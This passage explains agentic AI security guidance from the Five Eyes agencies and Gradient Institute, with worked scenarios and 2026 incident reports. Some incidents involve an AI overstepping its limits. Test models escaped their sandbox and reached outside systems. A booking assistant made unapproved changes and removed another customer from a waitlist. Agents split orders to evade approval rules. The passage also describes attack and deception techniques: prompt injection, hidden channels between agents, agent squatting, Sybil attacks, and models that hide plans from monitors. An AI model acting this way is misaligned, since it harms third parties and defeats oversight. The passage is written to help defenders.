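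### Five kinds of risk

The Five Eyes guidance sorts risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Category | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up badly before it runs | A scheduling component with broad access gives an attacker a way to the billing and refund agents |
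| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or obeys someone it should not | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asked it to |
| Structural | Failures spread through the connections between agents and tools | An orchestration fault grows until planning, retrieval and execution agents all fail |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment |

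The categories overlap. The guidance lists the procurement scenario under privilege, but the scenario ends with audit logs that look normal, which is also an accountability problem. If a company gave each category to a different team, different teams would probably end up handling parts of the same attack.

The procurement scenario also involves agents relying on each other. The company checked the procurement agent's permissions once, when it deployed the agent. Other agents then gradually came to rely on its output, although nobody had decided that they should. A warehouse agent might, for example, start ordering stock whenever the procurement agent reports a signed contract. A review of permissions would not reveal this, because an agent needs no permission to rely on another agent's output. The company would have to check which outputs each agent uses.

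In the scheduling scenario, an attacker compromises a third-party component that a customer support agent uses. The support agent still relies on permission checks made at start-up, so the attacker can reach sensitive account functions. Nothing separates the support agent from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker moves on to them.

### How a small fault spreads

In the longest scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate tasks to each other with few checks. A small orchestration fault, not caused by an attacker, makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks. If every failed subtask turned into three new ones, six rounds would produce 729 of them. The extra messages and tool calls use up the system's resources, and some steps fail. Agents fill the gaps with invented output, which other agents accept as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks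 a malicious tool, and the tool's replies contain instructions that compromise another agent. The attacker exploits the remaining agents' trust in the compromised agent to spread false information and read the company's documents.

The agencies cite no case in which all of this happened, and a sequence with so many steps is unlikely to finish. The scenario is more useful for showing where to intervene. A limit on hand-offs would stop it before resources ran out, and the agencies recommend limiting agents' use of resources and interrupting long-running tasks. A list of approved tools would stop it later, when the agent tries to use the malicious one.

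The agencies use "rogue agent" to mean a compromised agent that works against the system from inside. It can spread false information, exploit the votes agents use to reach agreement, or pass plans to other agents through hidden channels. For example, two agents that are not allowed to message each other could leave notes in the titles of calendar events. An attacker may not need to break into an existing agent, and could instead use agent "squatting", which means publishing a malicious agent under a name close to a legitimate one and waiting for others to connect to it. Squatting matters most for systems that find new partners while they run, which A2A is partly meant to support.

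Attackers can also target the messages. They can read them to learn how the system works, or alter them to change an account number before it reaches the payments agent. In a replay, the attacker resends a genuine message. If the attacker resends the orchestrator's request for a $4,200 payment, the supplier gets paid twice because everything in the second copy is correct.

Sub-agents that operators cannot see also make errors harder to trace. In the accountability scenario, several agents, each with a limited view, contribute to a payment that turns out to be wrong. The logs are fragmented, and the agencies say it becomes hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. Running the request again may not help, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Complete logs would help, but the agencies concede that agents' logs are very large and often repetitive.

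### Identities, roles and delegations

Most of the matching recommendations concern agents' identities and permissions. Each agent should be a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. If five agents share a key, a log entry signed with it could have come from any of them, and an attacker who steals the key can pose as all five.

The Five Eyes guidance also calls for a trusted registry that ties each identity to an authorised role. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and the operator should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison can easily miss short-lived sub-agents, since one that exists for 90 seconds will usually fall between two hourly checks. The refusal rule covers that gap only if the sub-agent needs its own key. If it borrows its parent's key, neither the registry nor the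 comparison will show that it exists.

The agencies suggest three roles, "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. These roles closely match the invoice system, where the retrieval agent reads, the payments agent acts, and the orchestrator should be unable to do either directly. The agencies also say organisations should control the hand-offs between agents, since separating the roles achieves little if the Actuator carries out whatever the Orchestrator passes on.

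The agencies recommend expiry timers and "recorded grant chains" for delegation, but do not describe what the record should contain. For the $40,000 bill, a useful record might show that the manager granted the orchestrator authority to pay up to $5,000 until 6 p.m., and that the orchestrator granted the payments agent authority to pay one invoice within the next hour. A check at the bank connection would then apply the lowest limit in the chain and refuse the payment. The agencies also advise having a central service verify identity and authorisation for every request, which would provide a place for this check.

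The exact wording is less helpful. The agencies tell organisations to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, this allows unapproved delegation if it has a timer and a record. The agencies almost certainly mean that every delegation needs approval, a time limit and a record, but a bank that copied the sentence into a supplier's contract could still face a dispute over its meaning.

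### Logs, isolation and testing

The agencies want unified audit logs of all interactions between agents. They also want agents isolated in enclaves, or separate zones, from which they cannot write to the logs. To do both, the company has to make the surrounding software record each message as it passes, so that agents cannot edit the record of their own behaviour. The same software should give each transaction a number that stays with it across agents, so that related entries in the log can be linked.

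Isolation also means putting high-risk agents in separate domains, so that an attacker who takes over a retrieval agent does not automatically reach a payments agent. The agents still have to exchange data to do their work, so the attacker can still pass a forged account number to the payments agent.

The agencies recommend multi-agent red teaming, in which testers attack the agents as a group, and chaos testing, in which they deliberately break parts of the system. In the invoice system, testers could shut down the retrieval agent halfway through a batch and see whether the orchestrator waits, invents the missing amounts or pays the same invoices twice. The agencies also suggest testing an agent both alone and with other agents, since it may behave differently around them. They do not say how many runs are enough or what result counts as a pass.

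An outside auditor could check several of these measures, but only after the organisation makes some decisions that the agencies leave open. The tests and decisions below are examples.

| Recommendation | What an auditor could test | What the organisation has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity for each agent | Whether any two agents share a key | Whether every sub-agent gets its own key |
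| Trusted registry | Whether the system refuses an unregistered agent | How often to compare the registry with running agents |
| Recorded grant chains | Whether a payment picked at random leads back to a person | What each record contains and how long a grant lasts |
| Unified logs | Whether one transaction can be followed across all agents | How much to record and how long to keep it |
| Isolation | Whether a forbidden connection fails | Which agents count as high-risk |
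| Multi-agent red teaming | Whether testers attacked the agents together | Scenarios, number of runs and pass mark |

### Finding hazards with STPA

The agencies argue that analysing components one by one is not enough, because many security problems arise from how they interact. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. An analyst identifies the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then works out how each control action could be unsafe and what could cause it to be.

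In the invoice system, the loss is money paid to a fraudster, and the hazard is a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier. The manager controls the orchestrator, which controls the payments agent, which controls the bank transfer. The bank's confirmation travels back up the chain. The table applies STPA's four standard types of unsafe control action to the orchestrator's instruction to pay.

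| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator gives it when it should not | It requests payment to an account that the supplier does not own |
| The orchestrator fails to give it when needed | It never requests the payment, and the supplier stops deliveries |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It arrives before anyone has confirmed a change of account |
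| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A recurring payment continues after the contract has ended |

The analyst then asks why the orchestrator would request payment to the wrong account. Its only information about the account comes from the invoice. The bank's confirmation does not correct the mistake, because it shows only that the money arrived. The design therefore lacks feedback on whether the account is the right one, which protected supplier records would provide. The method suits the forged-invoice problem because the analyst can reach this conclusion without finding a faulty agent.

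STPA works backwards from the harm, while CSA Singapore's taint tracing follows untrusted data forwards. STPA can therefore also catch failures that involve no untrusted data, such as the refund agent and the revenue agent that block each other in IMDA's example. STPA does not estimate how likely a failure is, and two analysts may draw the same system's controls differently.

Sub-agents complicate the drawing because the system can add controllers after the analysis. An analyst can partly address this by treating "create a sub-agent" as a control action and asking the same four questions about it. For example, an orchestrator could give a sub-agent too many permissions or leave it running after its task ends. The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA for security, and CAST, a related method for investigating incidents. All three methods appear in the chapter on future risks,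 among steps for security practitioners and researchers, so operators could easily overlook them.

### Mutual TLS does not produce a signed record

The Five Eyes guidance tells developers to authenticate all calls between agents with mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation". But mutual TLS does not provide non-repudiation, the guarantee that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message because someone else can prove that it did.

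Once the orchestrator and the payments agent have proved their identities, they agree on temporary shared keys, which protect everything they send over that connection. Only the two of them have those keys, so the payments agent can be confident that a request it receives came from the orchestrator. But the payments agent could have created the same request itself, so anyone who doesn't already trust it can't rely on its log to show that the orchestrator sent the request.

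Mutual TLS can help show that two agents were connected at a given time, but it leaves no proof of what one asked the other to do. This matters even when one company owns both agents. Suppose $40,000 has gone missing and the payments agent's log contains a request attributed to the orchestrator. If an attacker controlled the payments agent, the attacker may have made up the request. If the agents belonged to different companies, the lack of proof could lead to a legal dispute.

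The usual remedy is for the orchestrator to sign each request with its own private key, which the payments agent never holds. The payments agent keeps the request and its signature so that an investigator can check both later. If the signed request also includes a unique number and an expiry time, the payments agent can recognise and refuse a replay.

The agencies recommend these measures elsewhere in the document, calling for signed commands in the chapter on operating agents and for integrity and freshness checks on messages in an appendix. An organisation that followed the whole document would have the evidence it needs. But a developer who reads only the design chapter could set up mutual TLS and wrongly report that non-repudiation is in place.

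A signature proves which key signed a message, but it doesn't prove that the message is safe to act on. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defences on a system of six agents. Signing messages and tracking where their contents came from together reduced injection between agents by 91%, but this figure doesn't show what signing achieves alone. Tracking probably matters a great deal, because a compromised agent can put a valid signature on a malicious message.

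Nandy also tested cleaning text at the boundaries between agents, limiting each role's tools, and looking for unusual communication. With all four defences in place, the share of injection attempts that succeeded fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting tools by role eliminated privilege escalation in the tests. This supports the agencies' advice on separate roles, although Nandy tested only one six-agent system.

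### Unmodified code can still misbehave

The agencies also want agents to use cryptographic attestation to prove that they are running "expected and unmodified code". In a common form of attestation, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. Another machine compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If someone replaces the payments agent's software with a version that diverts 1% of each payment, the fingerprint changes and the other agents can refuse to deal with that agent. An auditor can test this by altering a harmless line of the agent's code and checking whether the others refuse.

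A prompt injection changes what an agent reads but not its code, so the retrieval agent can follow a hidden instruction in an invoice and still pass attestation afterwards. An agent with false information in its memory also passes unless the fingerprint covers the memory, but then normal memory updates would change the fingerprint too.

The fingerprint can cover the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This shows that the company is running the model it chose, but not that the choice was good. The agencies warn that models may behave differently under evaluation and that some have shown strategic deception. If the tests missed such behaviour, the model would still pass attestation. Many companies use models on a vendor's servers, where they cannot take a fingerprint and depend on whatever proof the vendor provides.

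### Agents that approve each other's actions

The Five Eyes guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. The agencies also suggest using redundant agents that check each other's outputs, and a second agent that compares new tasks with policy before they are carried out.

CSA Singapore's warning about correlated failure applies here too. Suppose a payment needs approval from three agents that each miss 10% of forged invoices. All three miss the same forgery 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if their errors are fully correlated. If half of each agent's misses come from a shared blind spot, at least 5% of forgeries will get past all three, and adding more agents with the same blind spot won't bring the rate below 5%.

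*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured such overlap in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

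Neither result shows how often two agents would miss the same forged invoice, since answering test questions is a different task. But both results are reasons not to assume by default that the agents' errors are independent. Buying the checkers from different vendors may help less than a company expects, especially if it buys the best model from each. The company could measure the overlap by giving all its checkers the same few hundred forgeries and counting how many they all miss.

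Agents can also make the same error because they rely on the same evidence. If three excellent checkers have only the forged invoice, the account number will look plausible to all of them. A simple program that looks up the supplier's account adds information that none of the three had. The agencies' advice to confirm critical facts against multiple sources is therefore better than their advice to have agents validate each other.

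The agencies leave open how many approvals an action needs, which matters if an attacker controls one of the checkers. Suppose three agents check invoices, the attacker controls one, and the other two each independently miss 10% of forgeries. If two approvals are enough, a forgery passes when either of the other two agents misses it, which happens 19% of the time. If all three must approve, both have to miss it, which happens 1% of the time. But requiring unanimity also stops about 14% of legitimate payments if each agent independently rejects 5% of legitimate invoices by mistake.

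### Is the advice too cautious or too general?

Businesses were rushing to adopt agents when the guidance appeared, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, so the advice to keep them to low-risk tasks went against the trend. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised the advice as using agents only where strictly necessary, which is a little stricter than the text. The agencies ask organisations to consider alternatives but don't require proof that an agent is necessary, and they describe how to increase an agent's access and autonomy in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate's launch notice (2026) also advised both limiting agents to low-risk tasks and deploying them incrementally.

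A better objection is that the caution has no end point. The agencies tell organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", but give no test for when that has happened. For example, an organisation that wants to let an agent make payments, rather than only prepare them, will find advice on continuous evaluation but no threshold for making that change.

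Caution can also weaken security, because attackers use agents too. In mid-2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published an update on AI model harnesses, the software built around one or more models to plan work, run tools, check results and coordinate agents. The agency described a Microsoft system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find, debate and prove software vulnerabilities. It also said that a good harness with mid-tier models can match the results of top models, and that defenders' advantage depends on adopting such tools at least as quickly as attackers do.

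This is hard to reconcile with limiting agents to non-sensitive tasks, since a list of ways to break into a company's software is very sensitive. The two positions are compatible if agents search for flaws and people verify and repair them, and ASD urges organisations to verify the results. But that would still allow agents to do sensitive work under supervision, which is more permissive than the limit in the guidance ASD signed in May.

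Forrester, a research and advisory firm, welcomed the caution but raised the other objection. Its *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls the document the first coordinated security guidance from several governments specifically for agents. Forrester expects public and private organisations to adopt it, but treats the agencies' comments on immature evaluation methods as an admission that general guidance has limits. It proposes its own framework, AEGIS, which has 39 controls and requires human approval before actions with irreversible effects.

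Forrester has a commercial interest in finding this gap, but it is real: the guidance leaves open decisions about registries, grant chains and test results. Some of the gap is unavoidable in a document for five countries and every kind of organisation, but the agencies could have explained what a grant chain records without making the advice less widely applicable. Besides OWASP's lists, they point readers to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

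Their reliance on human approval also has critics. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon deploy thousands of agents, and that human approval isn't always advisable. The bank with 400 applications a day to review has the same problem on a smaller scale. The agencies partly address this by reserving prior approval for high-impact actions and saying that designers or operators, not the agents, should decide which actions need it. A company that follows the low-risk advice should have few high-impact actions to approve.

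### Incidents and further advice

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes agencies warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They were warning about frontier models, the most capable available. An incident involving such models prompted more advice a month later.

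In a note of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI asked several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, to complete a benchmark of their maximum hacking ability. The models left their test environment to get the solution. They reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test, and the directorate stressed that this did not reflect normal deployment.

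The case is still relevant to the May recommendations because OpenAI had isolated the models, and the isolation failed through a previously unknown flaw. Attestation would not have helped either, because nobody had tampered with the models. ASD recommended several overlapping layers of controls, including for communication between agents, and strict controls over interactions between systems. It also encouraged organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI.

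On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published another note, about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. ASD, relaying an ABC News report, said the assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. ASD called this behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal through a loophole that its user did not intend.

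ASD responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That rule would not have prevented the incident, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task. The risk came from what the assistant could reach and change, and the harm fell on a stranger whose place in the queue depended on the gym's software. ASD's other advice fits the case better: people should limit an agent's access and approve its actions where they may affect others, and online services should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

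The central advice has not changed since these incidents. When the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security updated its edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 10 September, it still advised using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. ASD has meanwhile put more emphasis on the harness, the software around the model. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls there. The May document recommended filters for prompt injection, but said only that controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" the risks. IMDA similarly prefers limits enforced by ordinary software.

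On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments*, which gives advice on the kind of testing that had gone wrong in July. It covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which testers have weakened the safeguards. It recommends credentials that testers can revoke quickly and rehearsals of emergency shutdowns, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The May guidance remains ASD's main advice for systems in everyday use, which the November document does not cover.

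The Australian government may also start collecting better evidence of such failures. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*. Officials will consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that involve agents, but the review creates no duty to report and sets no start date.

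## Australia's report on agents from different organisations

The Five Eyes agencies recommend a registry of agents, a unified log and recorded delegations. A company can impose these on its own agents but not on its supplier's. The Gradient Institute report of 10 August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, is mainly about this limit. A company can apply some of the report's controls by itself. Others need a group of organisations with common rules, and nobody is yet in a position to apply the rest.

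The report comes from outside Australia's cybersecurity agency. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid for it and the Australian AI Safety Institute released it, according to Solomon's *When AI agents interact* (2026), a post for the government's National AI Centre. In a disclaimer, the government says it does not guarantee the report's accuracy or commit to any course of action. Gradient Institute lets each organisation choose from a range of controls, so a company cannot comply with the report or breach it. It refers readers to the Five Eyes guidance and other guidance for the security of individual agents.

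### Safe agents that fail together

The department also commissioned Gradient Institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), which covers agents that a single organisation controls. It describes six failure modes and gives a hypothetical example of each.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
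| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on another agent's mistake | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K units as 105K, and others buy materials and book trucks for the larger number |
| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently | A grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable", a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes another blackout |
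| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same model share its blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt each other's views without checking them | A planning panel follows its most assertive member and considers only social media |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly predicts what another knows or will do | One agent orders consoles to meet a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, which ends the surge |
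| Mixed motives | Agents pursue conflicting goals | A stock agent splits orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid an approval rule set by a cash-flow agent |

Tiberio Caetano, the institute's chief scientist, summed up the argument for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The console example supports this best. Ordering stock before a surge and raising the price are both sensible, so a test of either agent alone would probably find nothing wrong. The other examples support the argument less clearly. In the misread chart example, one agent makes a mistake and the others spread it. In the stock agent example, a good test of that agent alone might catch it dodging approvals.

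The 2026 Gradient Institute report cites a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so improving individual agents still helps. The report also cites Cemri and colleagues, who found that about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

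Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages: a simulation, an isolated copy of the real environment, a small pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. At each stage, testers should ask whether their tests are valid, meaning that they measure the right thing and predict what will happen in use. (The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), a web page about the report, wrongly presents the six failure modes as the result of a lack of validity.)

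Simulations leave things out, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 0.2% of simulated purchases go wrong and the factor is 10, the company should plan for 2%. They don't specify how large the factor should be, only that it should be larger when testers have less confidence in the simulation. The method also doesn't work for a fault that never appeared in the simulation, since ten times zero is zero. A company could instead start from the highest failure rate that its tests cannot rule out. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, so with a factor of 10 the company would plan for 10%.

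Reid and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real failures, partly because organisations protect their reputations. A year later, Gradient Institute still called such data scarce.

### Who sets the rules for both agents

The 2026 report divides multi-agent systems into three tiers. Under "singular governance", one organisation deploys every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept a common framework, which they may negotiate themselves or take from a platform such as an online marketplace. In "open environments", no authority covers all the agents. Gradient Institute compares the federated tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both countries follow a shared framework.

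| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The organisation issues each agent's identity and names its owner | A shared system links each agent to a participant | Nobody can issue identities to all agents, and some have none |
| Trust | The organisation knows where each agent came from | The agreement or platform vouches for participants | Each party verifies what it can and distrusts the rest |
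| Enforcement | The organisation can restrict or stop any agent | Each participant controls its own agents, and the framework can set penalties | Each party controls only its own agents |
| Liability | The organisation answers for all the agents | The agreement can divide liability and settle disputes | The law decides, if anyone can find the responsible party |

The tier depends on which rules bind both agents and has little to do with how well the parties know each other. A company's agent and its supplier's agent meet in an open environment if no agreement or platform rules cover them, even if the company has used that supplier for 20 years. If two strangers have both accepted a marketplace's rules, their agents are in the federated tier.

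The institute says an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. But it also warns that a customer may send an agent to a help desk built for people, and that tests meant to keep software out are becoming less effective. A company that deploys only one agent can therefore end up with a multi-agent system. It should check its public services for outside agents even if it has no plans to deal with other companies' agents.

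Much of the framework is meant for systems that few companies have built yet. The institute consulted ten people from industry and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, and that those dealing with the public usually give their agents narrow tasks. Stability Solutions, the company with 26 agents in IMDA's case studies, seems to be an exception.

### Controls within one organisation

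When one organisation runs every agent, the main risks are misunderstandings, errors that spread, and data that reaches the wrong person. The institute most often recommends structured messages, which IMDA also recommends. In the institute's example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a sentence that omits the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong city. A structured message would have shown an empty field for the departure airport, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

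The institute also suggests using different models to reduce shared blind spots, but its own best example shows that this does not always work. The agents that searched for the invented list of 93 contacts came from several companies, yet four of them spent more than eight hours each on the search.

Leaks are common when an agent works for several people. In a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Newer models may do better, but the institute also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that models become worse at withholding information as conversations get longer. A stronger control is to give the agents placeholders instead of the data. Ordinary software fills in the real values after checking that the recipient may see them.

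The institute recommends a maximum workload for each human reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. The bank with 400 applications a day could use this limit to answer AmChamSG's question about "adequate" oversight with a checkable number.

A company that stops an orchestrator must also stop its sub-agents, which may otherwise keep running with nobody in charge. The institute recommends that a shutdown pass down the chain automatically and that every agent have a time limit in case the shutdown does not reach it.

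### Agreements between organisations

Agents from different organisations can fail in all these ways, and their owners may also want different things. An agent might falsely claim to have finished a job, or build trust over many small deals and then cheat on a large one. The institute recommends that participants agree on standards of conduct, a process for disputes and a period in which either side can cancel. A platform can also keep a record of how each agent has behaved.

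Pricing agents may harm customers without cheating each other. The institute cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms did not use language models, but Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour when language models set prices in a simulation.

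The sellers profit from collusion, so they have little reason to look for it. The institute therefore wants the shared framework to require monitoring and the platform to watch for prices that move together. A platform would still have to distinguish collusion from sellers responding to the same rise in costs. It could also inspect the agents' written reasoning, but the institute warns that training agents to satisfy such a monitor could teach them to hide their plans.

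Agents can also deplete a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues simulated groups of five agents that shared a resource, such as a fishery, and discussed its use each month. Given neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted it quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available. A company that tells its agent to use less only leaves more for the others, so the institute prefers quotas or prices that the shared system enforces.

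The same applies to sudden mass reactions. If one energy retailer cuts its price, thousands of customers' agents could switch on the same day, then switch again when it raises the price to cope. Delays and automatic pauses could slow the cycle, but only if they apply to everyone.

### Dealing with strangers

In an open environment, an agent may be unable to tell whether another agent is confused or dishonest. Gradient Institute cites WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The deceivers won 70% of the games, although Werewolf is roughly balanced for competent human players. In a study by Kraidia and colleagues, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate between agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Both experiments included hidden opponents by design, so they don't show how many agents on the web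 are hostile.

Better evidence that attackers are active comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts at prompt injection there in 72 hours, whether or not they succeeded, including 60 duplicate posts from one account. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not itself an attack, but it makes the number of agents that support a claim nearly worthless as evidence.

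In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. It can register hundreds of agents that recommend each other, and a reputation system that counts recommendations will rate them highly. The institute proposes tying each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that all recommendations from the same source count as one.

Attackers can also reach agents through shared tools. If an attacker compromises a popular MCP server, every agent that uses it may receive malicious instructions along with the data it requested. Developers can sign their tools so that agents can check where a tool came from, and registries can withdraw bad ones. Agents should still treat the output of a signed tool as untrusted.

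Some risks in this tier are much more speculative. The institute discusses agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, and groups of agents that gain control of the registries others rely on. It says no one has observed agents capturing or writing their own infrastructure at scale. A company choosing controls today should probably prioritize those against fake identities and poisoned tools.

The institute describes two ways for a company to use an agent in an open environment. The company can restrict the agent to a few tools and a narrow task. Or it can let a more capable agent deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, an arrangement the institute calls "polycentric governance". The company's agent must then find them and verify that they follow the standards, using infrastructure that an attacker could also target.

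### A purchasing agent and two sellers

This example extends one from the Gradient Institute report. A company asks its purchasing agent to buy servers and gives it a limit of $20,000. The agent negotiates for several days with the agent of a known supplier, under an agreement that covers both. Meanwhile, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay $14,000.

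The company could have prevented this on its own by making the agent check its limit again before committing. The supplier may already have shipped the servers, so the company cannot reverse the deal by itself unless the agreement includes a cancellation period. If the order had been between two of its own departments, the company could have cancelled it.

The institute also recommends that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before they commit. The manager would then see the $14,000 price, but not that the two companies use a word differently. For example, both agents could confirm "delivery on 14 March" when the supplier means the day the servers leave its warehouse and the company means the day they arrive. The agreement therefore has to define words such as "delivery" as well as the format.

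If the companies later disagree about what happened, each has logs of only its own agent. The institute proposes that each participant sign its records and that a shared identity system allow the records to be linked. As with signed requests, a signature shows who made a record but doesn't show whether the record is true.

Now suppose the supplier runs out of stock, and the purchasing agent finds an unknown seller on the web offering the servers for $7,000. The seller's agent proposes moving to another messaging service and asks for a deposit. Four hundred agents have recommended the seller, but one person may have registered them all. The price is within the limit, so checking the limit again would not flag the purchase.

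| Control | Company's own agents | Known supplier's agent | Unknown seller's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the purchasing agent can spend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the other agent's logs | Yes | Only what the supplier shares | No |
| Test the agents together | Yes | If the supplier takes part | Only with a simulated seller |
| Define terms and message formats | The company decides | The agreement decides | Only if both follow the same voluntary standard |
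| Identify who is responsible for the other agent | From the company's records | Through the shared identity system | Only if an issuer the company trusts has verified the seller |
| Reverse a deal | Yes | Through a cancellation period or dispute process | Only if the seller agrees or the law helps |
| Stop the other agent | Yes | No, but a platform may suspend it | No |

The company still controls its own agent and could let it collect quotes in a fixed format, but not pay, follow the seller's links or move to another service. An employee would then investigate the seller and place the order. This is much safer, but the employee would still do much of the work the company wanted to automate.

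As a compromise, a company could let its agent buy from strangers only on marketplaces with suitable rules. The marketplace could verify the seller's identity, hold the payment until the servers arrive and suspend the seller for fraud. For many companies, this would be more practical than waiting for trustworthy infrastructure on the open web.

Payment companies already provide part of that infrastructure. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. This helps an honest seller recognise a legitimate buyer, but it does not show the buyer whether the seller will deliver.

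### What does not exist yet

Some of the controls depend on standards or services that do not exist yet. According to Gradient Institute, there are no comprehensive standards for evaluating a multi-agent system, even within one organisation. Organisations need shared environments to test their agents against each other, and researchers are still developing these. Identity systems from different vendors may also be incompatible.

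The technical standards for identifying agents in open environments are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. The institute suggests Let's Encrypt as a model. It gives websites free certificates automatically and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. However, Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls a web address, and a fraudster can pass that check. An agent's credential would have to identify the person or company responsible for it, which is harder to verify automatically.

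Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know everyone who relies on it. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly. If each one lasts an hour, a stolen one works for at most an hour, but an agent that runs for 30 days needs 720 of them.

Reputation systems depend on agents keeping the same identity, since an agent with a bad record can otherwise return under a new name. They also have to encourage criticism, because language models that combine reviews tend to give praise too much weight. The institute knows of no system in use that meets either requirement.

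No one can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms. Each operator can pause its own service, but no body coordinates the operators, and it is unclear whether the law would protect one that interrupted everyone's business to contain an attack. The institute leaves that question to lawmakers and regulators, along with other legal questions such as who should pay when many reasonable actions combine to cause harm.

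Drawing on the report, Solomon advises businesses to evaluate their agents together, agree on rules with other organisations before their agents interact, and assume that an agent may be attacked when it deals with anonymous parties. In that situation, Solomon also advises them to restrict the agent's access and have it use agreed standards for connecting. Companies can restrict access today, but agreed standards will help much less until there is a trusted way to check who is using them.

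## NIST's work on controls and identity for agents

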